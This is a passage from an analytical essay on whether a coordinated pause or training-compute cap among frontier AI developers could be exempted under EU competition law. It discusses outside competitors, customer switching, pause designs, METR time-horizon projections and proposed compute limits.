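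The accusation would be awkward for Anthropic if it signed the agreement. Stronger proof that its Chinese rivals depend on Claude would make it harder for Anthropic to cite those rivals as evidence that competition would continue without Anthropic.

### Chips, money and incentives

Chinese AI developers, like the outsiders in the Commission's shipping example, might be unable to add much capacity, because they can't buy all the advanced chips they want. In January 2026 the US government introduced licences, security audits and volume limits for exports of Nvidia's H200 chip, and some Chinese customs officials have blocked approved deliveries, according to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certificates.

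Moonshot partly gets around this problem by publishing its weights, because a European hosting company can download the model and sell access to it using its own chips. The model has 3 trillion parameters. If each takes up half a byte, the weights fill 1.5 terabytes, which is more than ten H200 chips can hold. A small business couldn't easily run that, but a hosting company or a large bank could. The chip shortage therefore limits Moonshot's work on its next model more than it limits Europeans' use of the current one. Alibaba hasn't published the weights of Qwen4-Max, so European companies can't host it in the same way.

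Moonshot also can't recall published weights, so customers could go on using Kimi K3.1 Pro even if Moonshot joined the pause or went bankrupt. But companies that only host models compete on price and speed, not on developing the next frontier model.

Mistral, a French company, is the main European candidate. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said in September that the American lead was "not extremely large" and that Mistral's next model would narrow it "very significantly" (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). He added that Mistral was raising money for the computing power it needed. The company has no plans to slow down, which is good evidence that it has the incentive to compete.

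Mistral's capacity is more doubtful. DW reports that it raised about €1.7 billion in September 2025, at a valuation of nearly €12 billion. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion the following May, about 70 times as much, according to Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* RTÉ reports that Mistral is adding computing capacity and will rent some of it to other AI labs. But EU Alternative's *The State of European AI* places Mistral's April 2026 model below the global frontier. Gerut (2026), in *‘Getting control where we can’*, notes that most of the chips for Europe's "sovereign" AI come from the United States. A court would be unlikely to accept Mensch's forecast for an unreleased model without test results to support it.

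The signatories could also name possible new entrants. They could point out that DeepSeek, Mistral, Moonshot and xAI (now SpaceXAI) all started in 2023 and had competitive models within two or three years. But entry is getting more expensive. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) that the cost of the most expensive training runs was growing by a factor of 2.4 a year and would pass $1 billion by 2027. DeepSeek raised $7.5 billion at a valuation of $50 billion, according to the newsletter *AI #173*.

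An entrant that fails can sell its chips, but it can't recover what it spent on training. Germany's Aleph Alpha secured a €500 million investment package and stopped competing at the frontier about a year later, according to EU Alternative. A start-up founded on the first day of a one-year pause would probably have nothing to offer before the pause ended.

Large technology companies are more plausible entrants, since they already have chips, data centres and customers. Amazon, for example, published Ergo's weights on 1 December. But it has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and if Anthropic signed the agreement, Amazon would reduce the value of that investment by taking Anthropic's customers. An authority would want to know how much this weakened Amazon's incentive to compete.

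### Whether European customers would switch

A rival outside the agreement does little to preserve competition in the EU if EU customers can't use its models. Meta's 2025 licence for Llama 4 gave people and companies based in the EU no right to use its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop handling Italian users' data, and that July the Czech government banned DeepSeek's products from state offices. Customers who run the weights of Chinese models on European servers don't have to send their data to China, though some will still distrust the models.

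Competition from outsiders also depends on whether their models are good enough for real work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think that Kimi K3 and another Chinese model, GLM 5.3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. DeepSeek-R1 caused a sensation in January 2025, but they write that nobody used it for economically valuable work. By Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind the frontier at release and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, which isn't a huge difference. But customers may care less about the gap than about whether a model can do the job, and more outsiders now have models that can do it.

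There is some evidence that customers use open models on a large scale. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, an American company that hosts them, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume that OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March. But that figure isn't limited to Europe, and the two volumes come from different months.

The evidence from Europe is less favourable to the signatories. *Europe's AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026) reports that the region relies heavily on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Mistral has important customers, including the French armed forces, according to Gizmodo. But Sacra's *Mistral Building Europe's Sovereign Stack* concludes that European banks, ministries and industrial companies choose Mistral largely because they can run its models in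 their own data centres. Purchases made for that reason don't prove that a software company would switch from OpenAI to Mistral if OpenAI stopped improving its models.

For better evidence, the signatories could ask European customers what they used instead when US export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models in June. The signatories' case would be weaker if most customers switched to OpenAI or Google and those companies also planned to sign, but much stronger if many switched to Mistral or Chinese models.

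Kahn reports that the British government responded to the episode by studying what damage losing access to American frontier models would do. It worried that even brief delays could harm productivity, which suggests that officials didn't think the available substitutes were good enough. Britain is outside the EU, but its businesses have much the same choice of models as EU businesses.

### The objections from Europe

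European companies reacted to Amodei's September essay with suspicion. According to Loeve and colleagues, Mistral said "some incumbents" were using the moment to consolidate their market position and push for regulation that favoured them. Raphael Auphan of Proton, a Swiss privacy software company, called the proposals "totally self-serving". The French finance minister, Roland Lescure, described the plan as "making everyone behind them slow down so they can stay in first place".

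Kristian Kersting, a professor of AI in Darmstadt, objected to a few large companies deciding what counts as dangerous, choosing their own inspectors and asking for an exemption from competition law. He called this regulatory capture, which usually means that an industry has shaped regulation to serve its own interests. Some Americans had similar doubts. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic, which wants to slow the race, is currently winning it.

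Whether a pause would entrench the leaders depends on who has to slow down. If only the leaders pause, the companies behind them, including Mistral, get a chance to catch up. Lescure's complaint makes more sense against a law or agreement that also binds those companies.

Whether Mistral could catch up also depends on the agreement's wording. It could draw level if the parties promise not to surpass the best model anyone now sells, but would have to stay behind if each party promises not to surpass the best model it now sells itself.

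Leaders could also entrench themselves through safety standards. Suppose governments or large customers began to require the tests and inspectors that the leaders had chosen. If compliance cost €20 million a year, a company with €10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it on compliance, while one with €100 million would spend 20%. Ben Brooks of Black Forest Labs, a German start-up, raised a related worry, saying that enforcing a gap between big labs and newcomers "on the basis of arbitrary thresholds" would discourage open innovation near the frontier.

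Amodei had already answered the charge of entrenchment when American critics made it in August. Kahn reports him saying that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and help smaller competitors. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most advanced models. He conceded that AI tends to concentrate economic power, because training and running powerful models takes so much computing power, but he didn't accept that only one or a few companies would survive.

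This is a reasonable answer for small companies but a weaker one to Brooks, because a successful newcomer would lose its exemption just as it became a serious rival. Under the fourth condition, one outsider at the frontier matters more than twenty far below it. A private agreement threatens newcomers less than a law would, since it doesn't bind those that don't sign.

Amodei also wrote in the September essay that coordinated pacing would give developers more time without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". Opposing lawyers would certainly quote this against the signatories, who, to satisfy the fourth condition, might have to prove that Chinese developers are close enough to take their customers.

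The signatories could also quote one of the European critics, Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face. He wrote that it was time "to accelerate", which suggests that some outsiders would have an incentive to compete harder during a pause. Their opponents would question whether outsiders had the capacity to do so. They would quote another critic, Daniel Abbou, the head of Germany's AI industry association, who said that European companies first needed to catch up on their "technological backlog".

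### Three possible memberships

The smallest plausible group is Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, the defendants in *Buist*. The two larger groups roughly match the second and third steps of Amodei's plan. The table's estimates of time gained assume that outsiders keep their present pace and that Kimi's 93-day lag is typical of the fastest outsiders.

| | Four American leaders | All Western developers | All developers, including Chinese ones |
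|---|---|---|---|
| Main outsiders | Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Amazon, Mistral | Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek | Hosts of existing open models, future entrants |
| Rivalry to build a better model | Several developers, some only months behind | Chinese developers only | None until somebody new enters |
| Outside options for customers who refuse Chinese models | Meta, Amazon, Mistral | Almost none | Almost none |
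| Time gained | About three months | About three months | Up to the length of the pause |
| Fourth condition | Probably met, if customers would switch | Doubtful | Probably not met |

The four American leaders would have the best case. Their combined share of European sales would probably be large, which would count against them, but their customers could choose among Chinese, American and European outsiders. Several of those outsiders have capable models and a strong reason to improve them. The signatories would have most difficulty proving that European businesses would switch. If the evidence showed that these businesses would rather wait a year for the next Claude than try Kimi or Mistral, the agreement could still fail.

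Adding the other Western developers would weaken the signatories' case for little benefit. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro launched with a higher score than Meta's latest model and was well ahead of Amazon's Ergo in December, so recruiting Meta, Amazon and Mistral would gain little or no time while Moonshot carried on. Recruiting them would also leave ministries and armies that refuse Chinese models with almost nobody to buy from except the signatories. If such customers made up a substantial part of European demand, the agreement could fail under Article 101(3) even if everyone else had a good alternative. The signatories could reply that these customers can run Chinese weights on their own servers, but they would need evidence that ministries and armies would agree to that.

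Western governments could make an agreement with this membership more useful by restricting chip sales to China. Amodei has long supported such restrictions, and AI CERTs reports that he compared the sales to arming adversaries with nuclear weapons. If Moonshot's lag grew from three months to a year, a Western pause could last up to a year before Moonshot caught up. But the longer lag would also leave the signatories without a close competitor, so they could no longer use Moonshot to defend the agreement.

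On Raschka's figures, the American leaders would gain more time by recruiting the Chinese developers and leaving out the slower Western ones. If the fastest outsider were as far behind as Ergo, a pause could gain almost six months, and European customers could still turn to Amazon, Meta and Mistral. Meta might well be closer behind than that, and it is hard to imagine the US government approving of such a group. Still, the example shows that a pause can gain time without including every developer.

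If every developer joined, they would have to rely on the Commission's more lenient view of competition on price and quality. Companies that host open models would add some pressure on price. New entrants would probably take too long to matter unless the pause lasted for years.

Chinese developers would be unlikely to join without their government's approval, and Amodei's third step is in any case a matter for governments. If the governments agreed on a pause and then required it by law, Article 101 would not prevent it. An agreement that includes Chinese developers, which would be the hardest to defend as a private agreement, is therefore also the most likely to need governments.

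## Temporary pauses in training

Even a pause that every frontier developer joined might meet the fourth condition if it was short enough. The European Commission usually expects some competition to survive throughout an agreement, but it accepts in section 9.4.4 of its 2023 Horizontal Guidelines that firms may eliminate competition for a limited period, as long as this "has no impact on the development of competition after that period elapses".

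The Commission's example is much milder than that. Competitors temporarily make less of one version of a product, which contains an unsustainable ingredient, while they introduce a sustainable substitute and teach consumers about it. The Commission thinks this will generally meet the fourth condition. But these firms limit only one version, can still compete on everything else, and are bringing out something new. The nearest equivalent in AI would be developers cutting back access to an old, easily misused model for two months while they launched a safer replacement, whereas a pause holds back the new product.

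The passage also has limited authority. The Commission cites no judgment to support it, so a court could more easily disregard it. It appears in the chapter on sustainability agreements, which may not cover AI safety.

### What developers would have to prove

The pause has to be limited in time, which is easy to show if the agreement contains an end date. The Commission gives no maximum length. An authority would probably compare the length of the pause with the industry's normal pace. A year is a short time for washing machines, which households keep for about a decade, but a frontier developer may release several models in that time. If the signatories kept renewing a three-month pause, an authority would probably add the periods together.

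Proving that the pause won't affect competition afterwards is much harder, because developers would have to predict this before they signed. The Commission's "no impact" test refers to the development of competition, not to release dates. Read literally, "no impact" would be almost impossible to achieve, since any pause changes when new models appear. Developers could reasonably argue that the pause had passed the test if they all resumed six months late and competed as hard as before, but it would clearly have failed if two of five had given up by then.

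The best evidence would come from earlier interruptions. Developers could show how quickly customers returned to the two models that Anthropic suspended in June 2026, or whether OpenAI's researchers regained their old pace after its training pauses. But each interruption affected one company while its rivals carried on, so they are limited evidence of what happens when several companies stop together.

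Biology provides an older example of a collective pause. In July 1974, Paul Berg and other leading scientists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists lifted most of the moratorium seven months later at a conference in Asilomar, California. The field evidently recovered, since research resumed under safety rules and the biotechnology company Genentech was founded in 1976. But most of the scientists who paused worked at universities and had no customers or investors to lose.

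### Alaga and Schuett's scheme

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused, as Felstead points out. Later that year, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published *Coordinated pausing*, which ties a pause to the results of safety tests rather than to the calendar. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sets out its five steps:

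1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure. They too stop work on similar models and publish no related research.
4. During the pause, researchers analyse the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
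5. Developers resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tried something like the first step when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, but neither promised to stop anything if a model failed.

How much competition the scheme removes depends largely on which models count as "similar". Suppose a model fails because it can help someone design a biological weapon. If only models trained on the same specialised biological data count as similar, developers can continue most of their work. If every model of about the same general strength counts, one failure by the leading developer stops training across the whole frontier. The signatories would need to agree on the definition in advance, because after a failure each would have an interest in how "similar" is defined.

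The ban on publishing also affects university researchers and others who never signed the agreement. They learn from the leading developers' papers and might fall behind if these stopped appearing. An agreement would be easier to defend if developers withheld only the details needed to reproduce the dangerous capability.

### How the legal risk rises with commitment

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, and Felstead assesses each under US law. In the mildest, developers promise nothing and pause only under public pressure. This carries little legal risk but may also achieve little. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing labs that each spend half their computing power on making models more capable. If one lab cuts this share almost to zero, the other two cut theirs only to 35%. The risk of catastrophe then falls by 27% as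 much as it would if all three labs cut their shares almost to zero. Gan's inputs are illustrative and include a 75% chance of catastrophe if no lab slows down.

In the most formal private version, the developers sign a contract. They pay a third party to test their models, tell each other about failures, and stop certain research until they reach the safety thresholds. Felstead considers the legal risk of this arrangement considerable.

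The developers could instead each sign a separate contract with the same auditor, promising to pause if their own model or anyone else's fails the auditor's tests. Felstead thinks that if the auditor were independent and the tests left no room for discretion, the companies could at least argue that a court should weigh the arrangement's benefits against its harm instead of condemning it outright. American courts do this for sports leagues, for example, because rival teams can't stage matches without agreeing on rules. The comparison seems weak, since AI companies produce frontier models without agreeing on anything.

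The fourth version is a law that requires developers to pause, and complying with it would not breach antitrust law. Felstead (2026), *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, also suggests a compromise in which Congress would amend a statute that protects joint research but excludes agreements to restrict output. The amendment would allow such agreements if they clearly reduced risk, responded to a specific danger such as a newly discovered capability, and went through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process.

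The ranking by legal risk would be similar in Europe, but a voluntary pause is riskier there if developers notify each other. After *T-Mobile Netherlands*, a developer would take a legal risk by privately telling its rivals it had stopped training, because this would remove an uncertainty that normally makes them hurry. It would do better to report the failed test to the EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models.

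Separate contracts with an auditor would not offer much protection in Europe either. In *Eturas* (2016), the operator of an online booking system sent a message to the travel agencies using it, saying that it was capping their discounts. The Court of Justice held that a court could presume that agencies aware of the message had taken part in a concerted practice, unless they distanced themselves from it. The auditor could be liable too. In *AC-Treuhand* (2015), the Court upheld fines on a consultancy that had organised meetings for cartels, although it sold none of the products.

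For the fourth condition, the scope of the commitment matters much more than its form. An auditor who can stop all frontier training can eliminate as much competition as a contract that stops it.

### Three ways to end a pause

A pause with a fixed end date fits the Commission's passage best. Developers can plan for the restart by keeping their researchers and ordering chips, and investors know how long they have to wait. But the date is not tied to the danger, so a six-month pause could end before the developers have solved the problem or continue long after they have.

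A pause that lasts until models pass a safety test is more closely tied to its purpose. It also helps with the third condition, that every restriction be indispensable, because the pause ends once the danger has gone. But nobody knows at the time of signing how long the pause will last. Researchers might fix the problem in three weeks or never, and developers would struggle to call a pause temporary if it could last forever.

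A pause would be much easier to defend if each developer could resume as soon as its own model passed than if everyone had to wait for the slowest. Under the first rule, the first developer to solve the safety problem gets a head start, so the signatories have a strong reason to keep competing on safety during the pause, which is a useful form of competition. Under the second, a developer gains nothing by solving the problem quickly, and a struggling developer can hold back its rivals by failing.

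The third possibility is a pause with no end date, such as one that lasts "until the signatories agree that it is safe to continue". This would almost certainly fall outside the Commission's passage, and it would give every signatory a veto over its competitors' products. A right to leave at a month's notice would reduce the problem, but the other signatories could then no longer rely on the pause.

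Developers could combine the first two approaches, so that each developer's obligation ended when its model passed the test or after six months, whichever came first. Expiry after six months would end only a developer's promise to its competitors. The developer would still have its own duties under the AI Act and could continue the pause alone. But it could also resume work on a model that still failed the test, and people worried about safety would object to that. If the signatories wanted to extend the agreement, they would have to assess it again with new evidence.

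### What pauses of three, six and twelve months would forgo

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the task length, in hours of work by a human expert, at which the model succeeds half the time. The tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

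Suppose the signatories' best model has a time horizon of 40 hours, about one working week, and that without a pause this would double every four months, growing by a factor of 2^(m/4) in m months. Suppose also that the fastest outsider is six months behind, with a horizon of about 14 hours, and keeps improving at the same rate. Finally, suppose the signatories all stop training completely and resume when the pause ends.

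| Length of pause | Signatories' horizon without a pause | Signatories' horizon after the pause | Outsider's horizon after the pause | Signatories' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 67 hours | 40 hours | 24 hours | 3 months |
| 6 months | 113 hours | 40 hours | 40 hours | None |
| 12 months | 320 hours | 40 hours | 113 hours | 6 months behind |

After a six-month pause, the signatories' customers would have models that could handle tasks about a third as long as those they could have handled without the pause. If progress then resumed at the old rate, the signatories would stay six months behind where they would have been, so this gap would never close. The delay counts mainly as harm under the second condition, that consumers receive a fair share of the benefits. The European Commission wants larger benefits the longer customers have to wait for them, and discounts future benefits.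 The fourth condition depends more on the outsider, which would be catching up throughout a six-month pause and would lead the market for the second half of a twelve-month pause.

The signatories would therefore have a commercial reason to keep the pause short. Amodei has acknowledged the geopolitical version of this problem, writing that Chinese projects would pull ahead if American companies slowed down by more than their lead over China (reported in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). That lead may be closer to three months than six, judging by the open-weight models Chinese developers have released.

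The doubling time affects how much customers lose but not who leads. A six-month pause erases a six-month lead at any growth rate, as long as the outsider keeps up its pace. If the outsider relied on copying the leaders and could progress only half as fast without them, the lead would last twelve months.

A four-month doubling time is fairly cautious. METR (2026) estimated in January that time horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), it puts the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months and the horizon of recent models at about a working week. At that rate, a twelve-month pause would forgo a tenfold increase, compared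 with eightfold at a four-month doubling time and 17-fold at the 89-day rate.

The table also assumes that the growth rate stays constant, and it may not. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability. If progress is still speeding up, the table understates what customers would lose.

The starting figure of 40 hours is less certain than the growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But a consistent error in the estimates of how long people take could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Multiplying the horizon by the same factor also may not mean the same increase in difficulty each time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian,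 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Customers might also lose less than these tests suggest, because real work is messier than test tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections based on METR's measure with internal data from two AI companies. The projected length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time was 33 times what OpenAI had recorded and 41 times what Google had. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than projected. An authority assessing a pause would therefore want to know how the signatories' customers use each new model, as well as how it scores on tests.

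### Whether rivalry would resume unchanged

Gan notes that if all developers comply equally, they keep their relative positions. But a pause that starts on the same day for everyone can affect them very differently. Suppose developer A releases a new model in May, B plans to release a better one in July, and both pause training from June to December. B's release moves to the following January, so A has the better model for eight months instead of two. If A uses that time to sign large customers to three-year contracts, B will still be at a disadvantage long after the pause ends.

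The agreement could avoid some of this by letting developers finish training runs that had already passed a certain stage, although this would delay the safety benefit. It could also allow customers who signed contracts during the pause to leave them without penalty when it ended. Secret training would give a cheating developer a head start, so the agreement could release the other signatories as soon as an auditor found a breach.

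A signatory losing its lead to an outsider would not in itself eliminate competition, because Article 101 protects competition rather than any one company's position. If a pause let Mistral or Moonshot catch up with OpenAI, competition might well be stronger afterwards. The pause would do lasting harm if a signatory lost so much money or so many staff that it could no longer compete. Anthropic and OpenAI, which depend on new investment, are more exposed to this risk than Google, which has a large advertising business.

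Researchers who joined to build the next frontier model might not wait a year, and they can leave together. In November 2023, within days of the board dismissing Sam Altman, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft. If researchers moved to companies outside the agreement or founded new ones, they would strengthen competition during the pause, but their old employer might struggle to restart training. If they gathered at the richest signatory, the pause would leave fewer serious competitors.

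Promising not to hire each other's staff would be a legally risky way for the signatories to keep their researchers during a pause. In 2025 the Commission fined the food delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million for a cartel that included such a promise. It would be better to keep the pause narrow, so that researchers could continue with safety work, small experiments and cheaper versions of existing models. Each developer could also decide for itself to pay people to stay.

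Information is harder to take back than staff. If the signatories checked each other's compliance themselves, they would know each other's plans when they restarted. Even if they were told only that a model had failed a test for hacking ability, they would learn that somebody had made a breakthrough in that area. An independent auditor should therefore hold the details and give the signatories only what they need, such as an instruction to stop work on models of a certain type, without naming the developer. The auditor's staff should not work for any signatory for some time afterwards.

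The table assumed that progress would resume at its old rate, but developers might have much more computing power by then. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months whether or not developers pause, and research speed rises with the square root of computing power. After a twelve-month pause, developers would have four times as much computing power as before and could do research twice as fast. On these assumptions, a twelve-month pause at the start of an 18-month stretch of development would delay its end by only about five months. A six-month pause would delay it by less than two and a half months.

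This would reduce the lasting loss to customers and could intensify competition after the pause. It would also reduce the time gained, though the developers could use their spare chips for safety research in the meantime. Gan assumes that a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability by almost two thirds. That figure comes from fitting the model to a forecast, not from measurement.

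The calculation depends on developers continuing to buy chips. During a long pause, investors might refuse to pay for data centres that nobody could use for training, and a developer that had cancelled its orders could take years to recover. Another might have committed its spare capacity to customers on long contracts, leaving it unavailable for training when the pause ended. The agreement should therefore leave each developer free to buy chips, build data centres and prepare its next training run. A limit on buying chips would prevent a rush at the end of the pause, but it would prolong the harm to competition.

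The signatories might also get used to cooperating. Felstead warns that any safety coordination mechanism needs conditions to stop it from becoming "cover for ordinary collusion". Miguel Fonseca and Hans-Theo Normann tested a related effect in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (2012), a laboratory experiment in which people played firms that set prices. Groups that had been able to talk continued to collude successfully after they could no longer do so.

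William Kovacic and colleagues (2007) found similar evidence in a real cartel, the vitamin makers that fixed prices in the 1990s. After the cartel ended, prices fell back where there were three or more producers but tended to stay high where there were only two. AI developers would be more tempted to break away than vitamin makers, because a much better model can win far more customers than a small price cut. But the result is another reason to want several capable developers when the pause ends.

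Developers could reduce this risk by communicating only through the auditor, keeping a record that an authority could inspect, and setting the arrangement to end automatically. Above all, each should decide separately when to restart and what to build, without telling the others. They would also need to be careful afterwards, because lawyers may treat earlier contacts as part of a later agreement. According to Huamani, the plaintiffs in *Buist* already allege that the September coordination began to take shape months earlier, and they cite the statement that AI company employees signed in July. If the former signatories all delayed their next models a year after a pause had ended, their customers would probably make the same argument.

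## Limits on training compute

A pause stops developers from building better models, while a compute cap limits only one of the inputs they need. Developers who may use no more than 10^27 FLOP to train any one model can still look for better algorithms and training data, so they still compete in innovation, at least to some extent.

An agreed cap would have to specify which computing counts. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict a huge amount of text. Post-training now consists largely of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever worked. A finished model can also do better on a hard question if it computes for longer before answering. A cap on pretraining alone would leave developers free to compete on post-training and on computing at the time of use. Both are important. Epoch AI found an acceleration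 in most of its capability measures, which began at about the time developers started using much more of both.

### Proposals for a cap

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants hard global limits on the compute used to train and run AI models. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) gives example limits of 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP per second for running a model. One Nvidia H100 chip performs very roughly 10^15 operations per second, so the limit on running a model equals the capacity of about 100,000 H100s.

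Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* defines training compute broadly, to include data preparation, fine-tuning and the compute behind any other AI model that produced some of the training data. A developer that distilled a rival's model would therefore have to add the rival's compute to its own total. This would close a loophole, but it would also remove a cheap way for smaller developers to catch up.

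Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligent AI for two decades, propose much lower limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the treaty would require monitoring of training runs above 10^22 FLOP and prohibit post-training above 10^23 FLOP and any training above 10^24 FLOP. It would cover computing clusters as small as 16 H100s, which could reach 10^24 FLOP in about two years at full speed. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI finished in 2022, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 20 times the treaty's upper limit on training.

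A third proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which Andrea Miotti co-wrote, would ban the development of AI systems above an agreed threshold.

All three proposals are for states, and Article 101 would not prevent states from legislating such limits. If developers adopted the same limits by contract, they would need an exemption. Developers who did not sign could still use as much compute as they liked, which makes a contract less effective than a treaty but makes the fourth condition easier to meet.

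The level of the cap matters even more under a contract. Every frontier developer passed MIRI's limit years ago, so a private agreement to observe it would end frontier training and amount to a pause with no end date. Aguirre's limit leaves much more room, but developers no longer publish the size of their training runs, so outsiders can't tell how much it would constrain them in late 2026.

MIRI's draft also restricts dangerous AI research, since better methods would otherwise undermine the limit on compute. States can reasonably adopt both restrictions together. But if competitors agreed not to look for better algorithms, they would give up the rivalry that makes a compute cap easier to defend than a pause.

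The cap would also need revising. Officials could do this under a treaty, but under a contract the developers themselves would have to meet every year or so to decide how much of their main input each may use. They would do better to let an independent body set the cap.

### How quickly better methods outgrow a cap

Better algorithms and data let a developer get the same result from fewer operations. Effective compute, which measures this, is the amount of training compute a developer would have needed to get its current result with the methods that existed when the cap began. If the cap is C and methods become g times as efficient each year, effective compute after t years is C × g^t.

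Suppose the cap is 10^27 FLOP and training efficiency triples each year. A run at the cap then has an effective compute of 3 × 10^27 FLOP after one year, 9 × 10^27 after two and 27 × 10^27 after three. After three years, developers could keep to the cap and still train a model as good as one that needed 27 times as much compute when the cap was set.

The result depends heavily on the assumed rate. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. This equals 2.8-fold progress a year, close to the assumed rate. The margin of error, 5 to 14 months, gives a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year.

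A more recent experiment produced a lower figure. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations. In runs of 10^19 FLOP, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient over six years, which is equivalent to multiplying efficiency by 1.9 each year.

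AI companies are also rumoured to make tenfold efficiency gains each year. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that they calculate this figure by estimating how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match this year's largest model. But this year's model is usually larger than last year's, and some methods work better in larger runs, so part of the gain comes from the extra compute. In an example with invented numbers, Davidson shows a gain of about 3.3 times falling to 2.5 times when compute stays the same. Since a cap keeps compute the same, the relevant gain is the one measured at constant compute.

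| Source of the rate | Gain per year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8 | 2.8 | 8 | 23 |
| Patel and Han | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 6.7 |
| Rumours | 10 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

*Effective compute under a fixed cap, in units of 10^27 FLOP.*

Patel and Han's estimate is the latest based on an experiment, but their runs were 100 million times smaller than the cap. They warn that for large models, better data may matter less and some algorithms may matter more. The true rate at the frontier could easily be higher than their estimate, but it would have to be more than five times higher to match the rumours.

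Even a cap that loosens this quickly would slow progress. Suppose that without the cap, developers would keep quadrupling their training compute every year, as they roughly have for the past decade. With efficiency also tripling each year, effective compute would grow twelvefold a year, reaching 1,728 times its starting level after three years. That is almost 11 doublings, compared with fewer than five under the cap. AI models tend to improve by similar amounts each time effective compute doubles, so progress under the cap would continue at a little under half its normal speed.

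To hold effective compute steady, the parties could lower the cap by two thirds every year, from 10^27 FLOP to about 3.7 × 10^25 after three years. This would not end their rivalry. If one developer's methods improved fourfold a year while the others' improved threefold, its effective compute would be 2.4 times theirs after three years. However, each discovery would lower the cap for everyone once the others learned of it, so developers would have a good reason to hide their discoveries from whoever set the cap.

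### What OpenAI's record adds

On 22 November, OpenAI published unusually direct evidence of recent progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), its chief scientist disclosed the pretraining loss of its models going back to GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the tester takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averages the results. OpenAI measured loss on a sample of its own computer code that it had kept out of training.

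METR analysed the record two days later. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data and finds that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gives to the correct token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

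These figures don't show how quickly a compute cap would become less restrictive, because they don't separate the effect of compute from other causes. OpenAI's chart shows each model's date but not the number of operations used to train it, and Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without such a chart, METR's analysis can show that progress sped up, but not how much of it a compute cap would have prevented.

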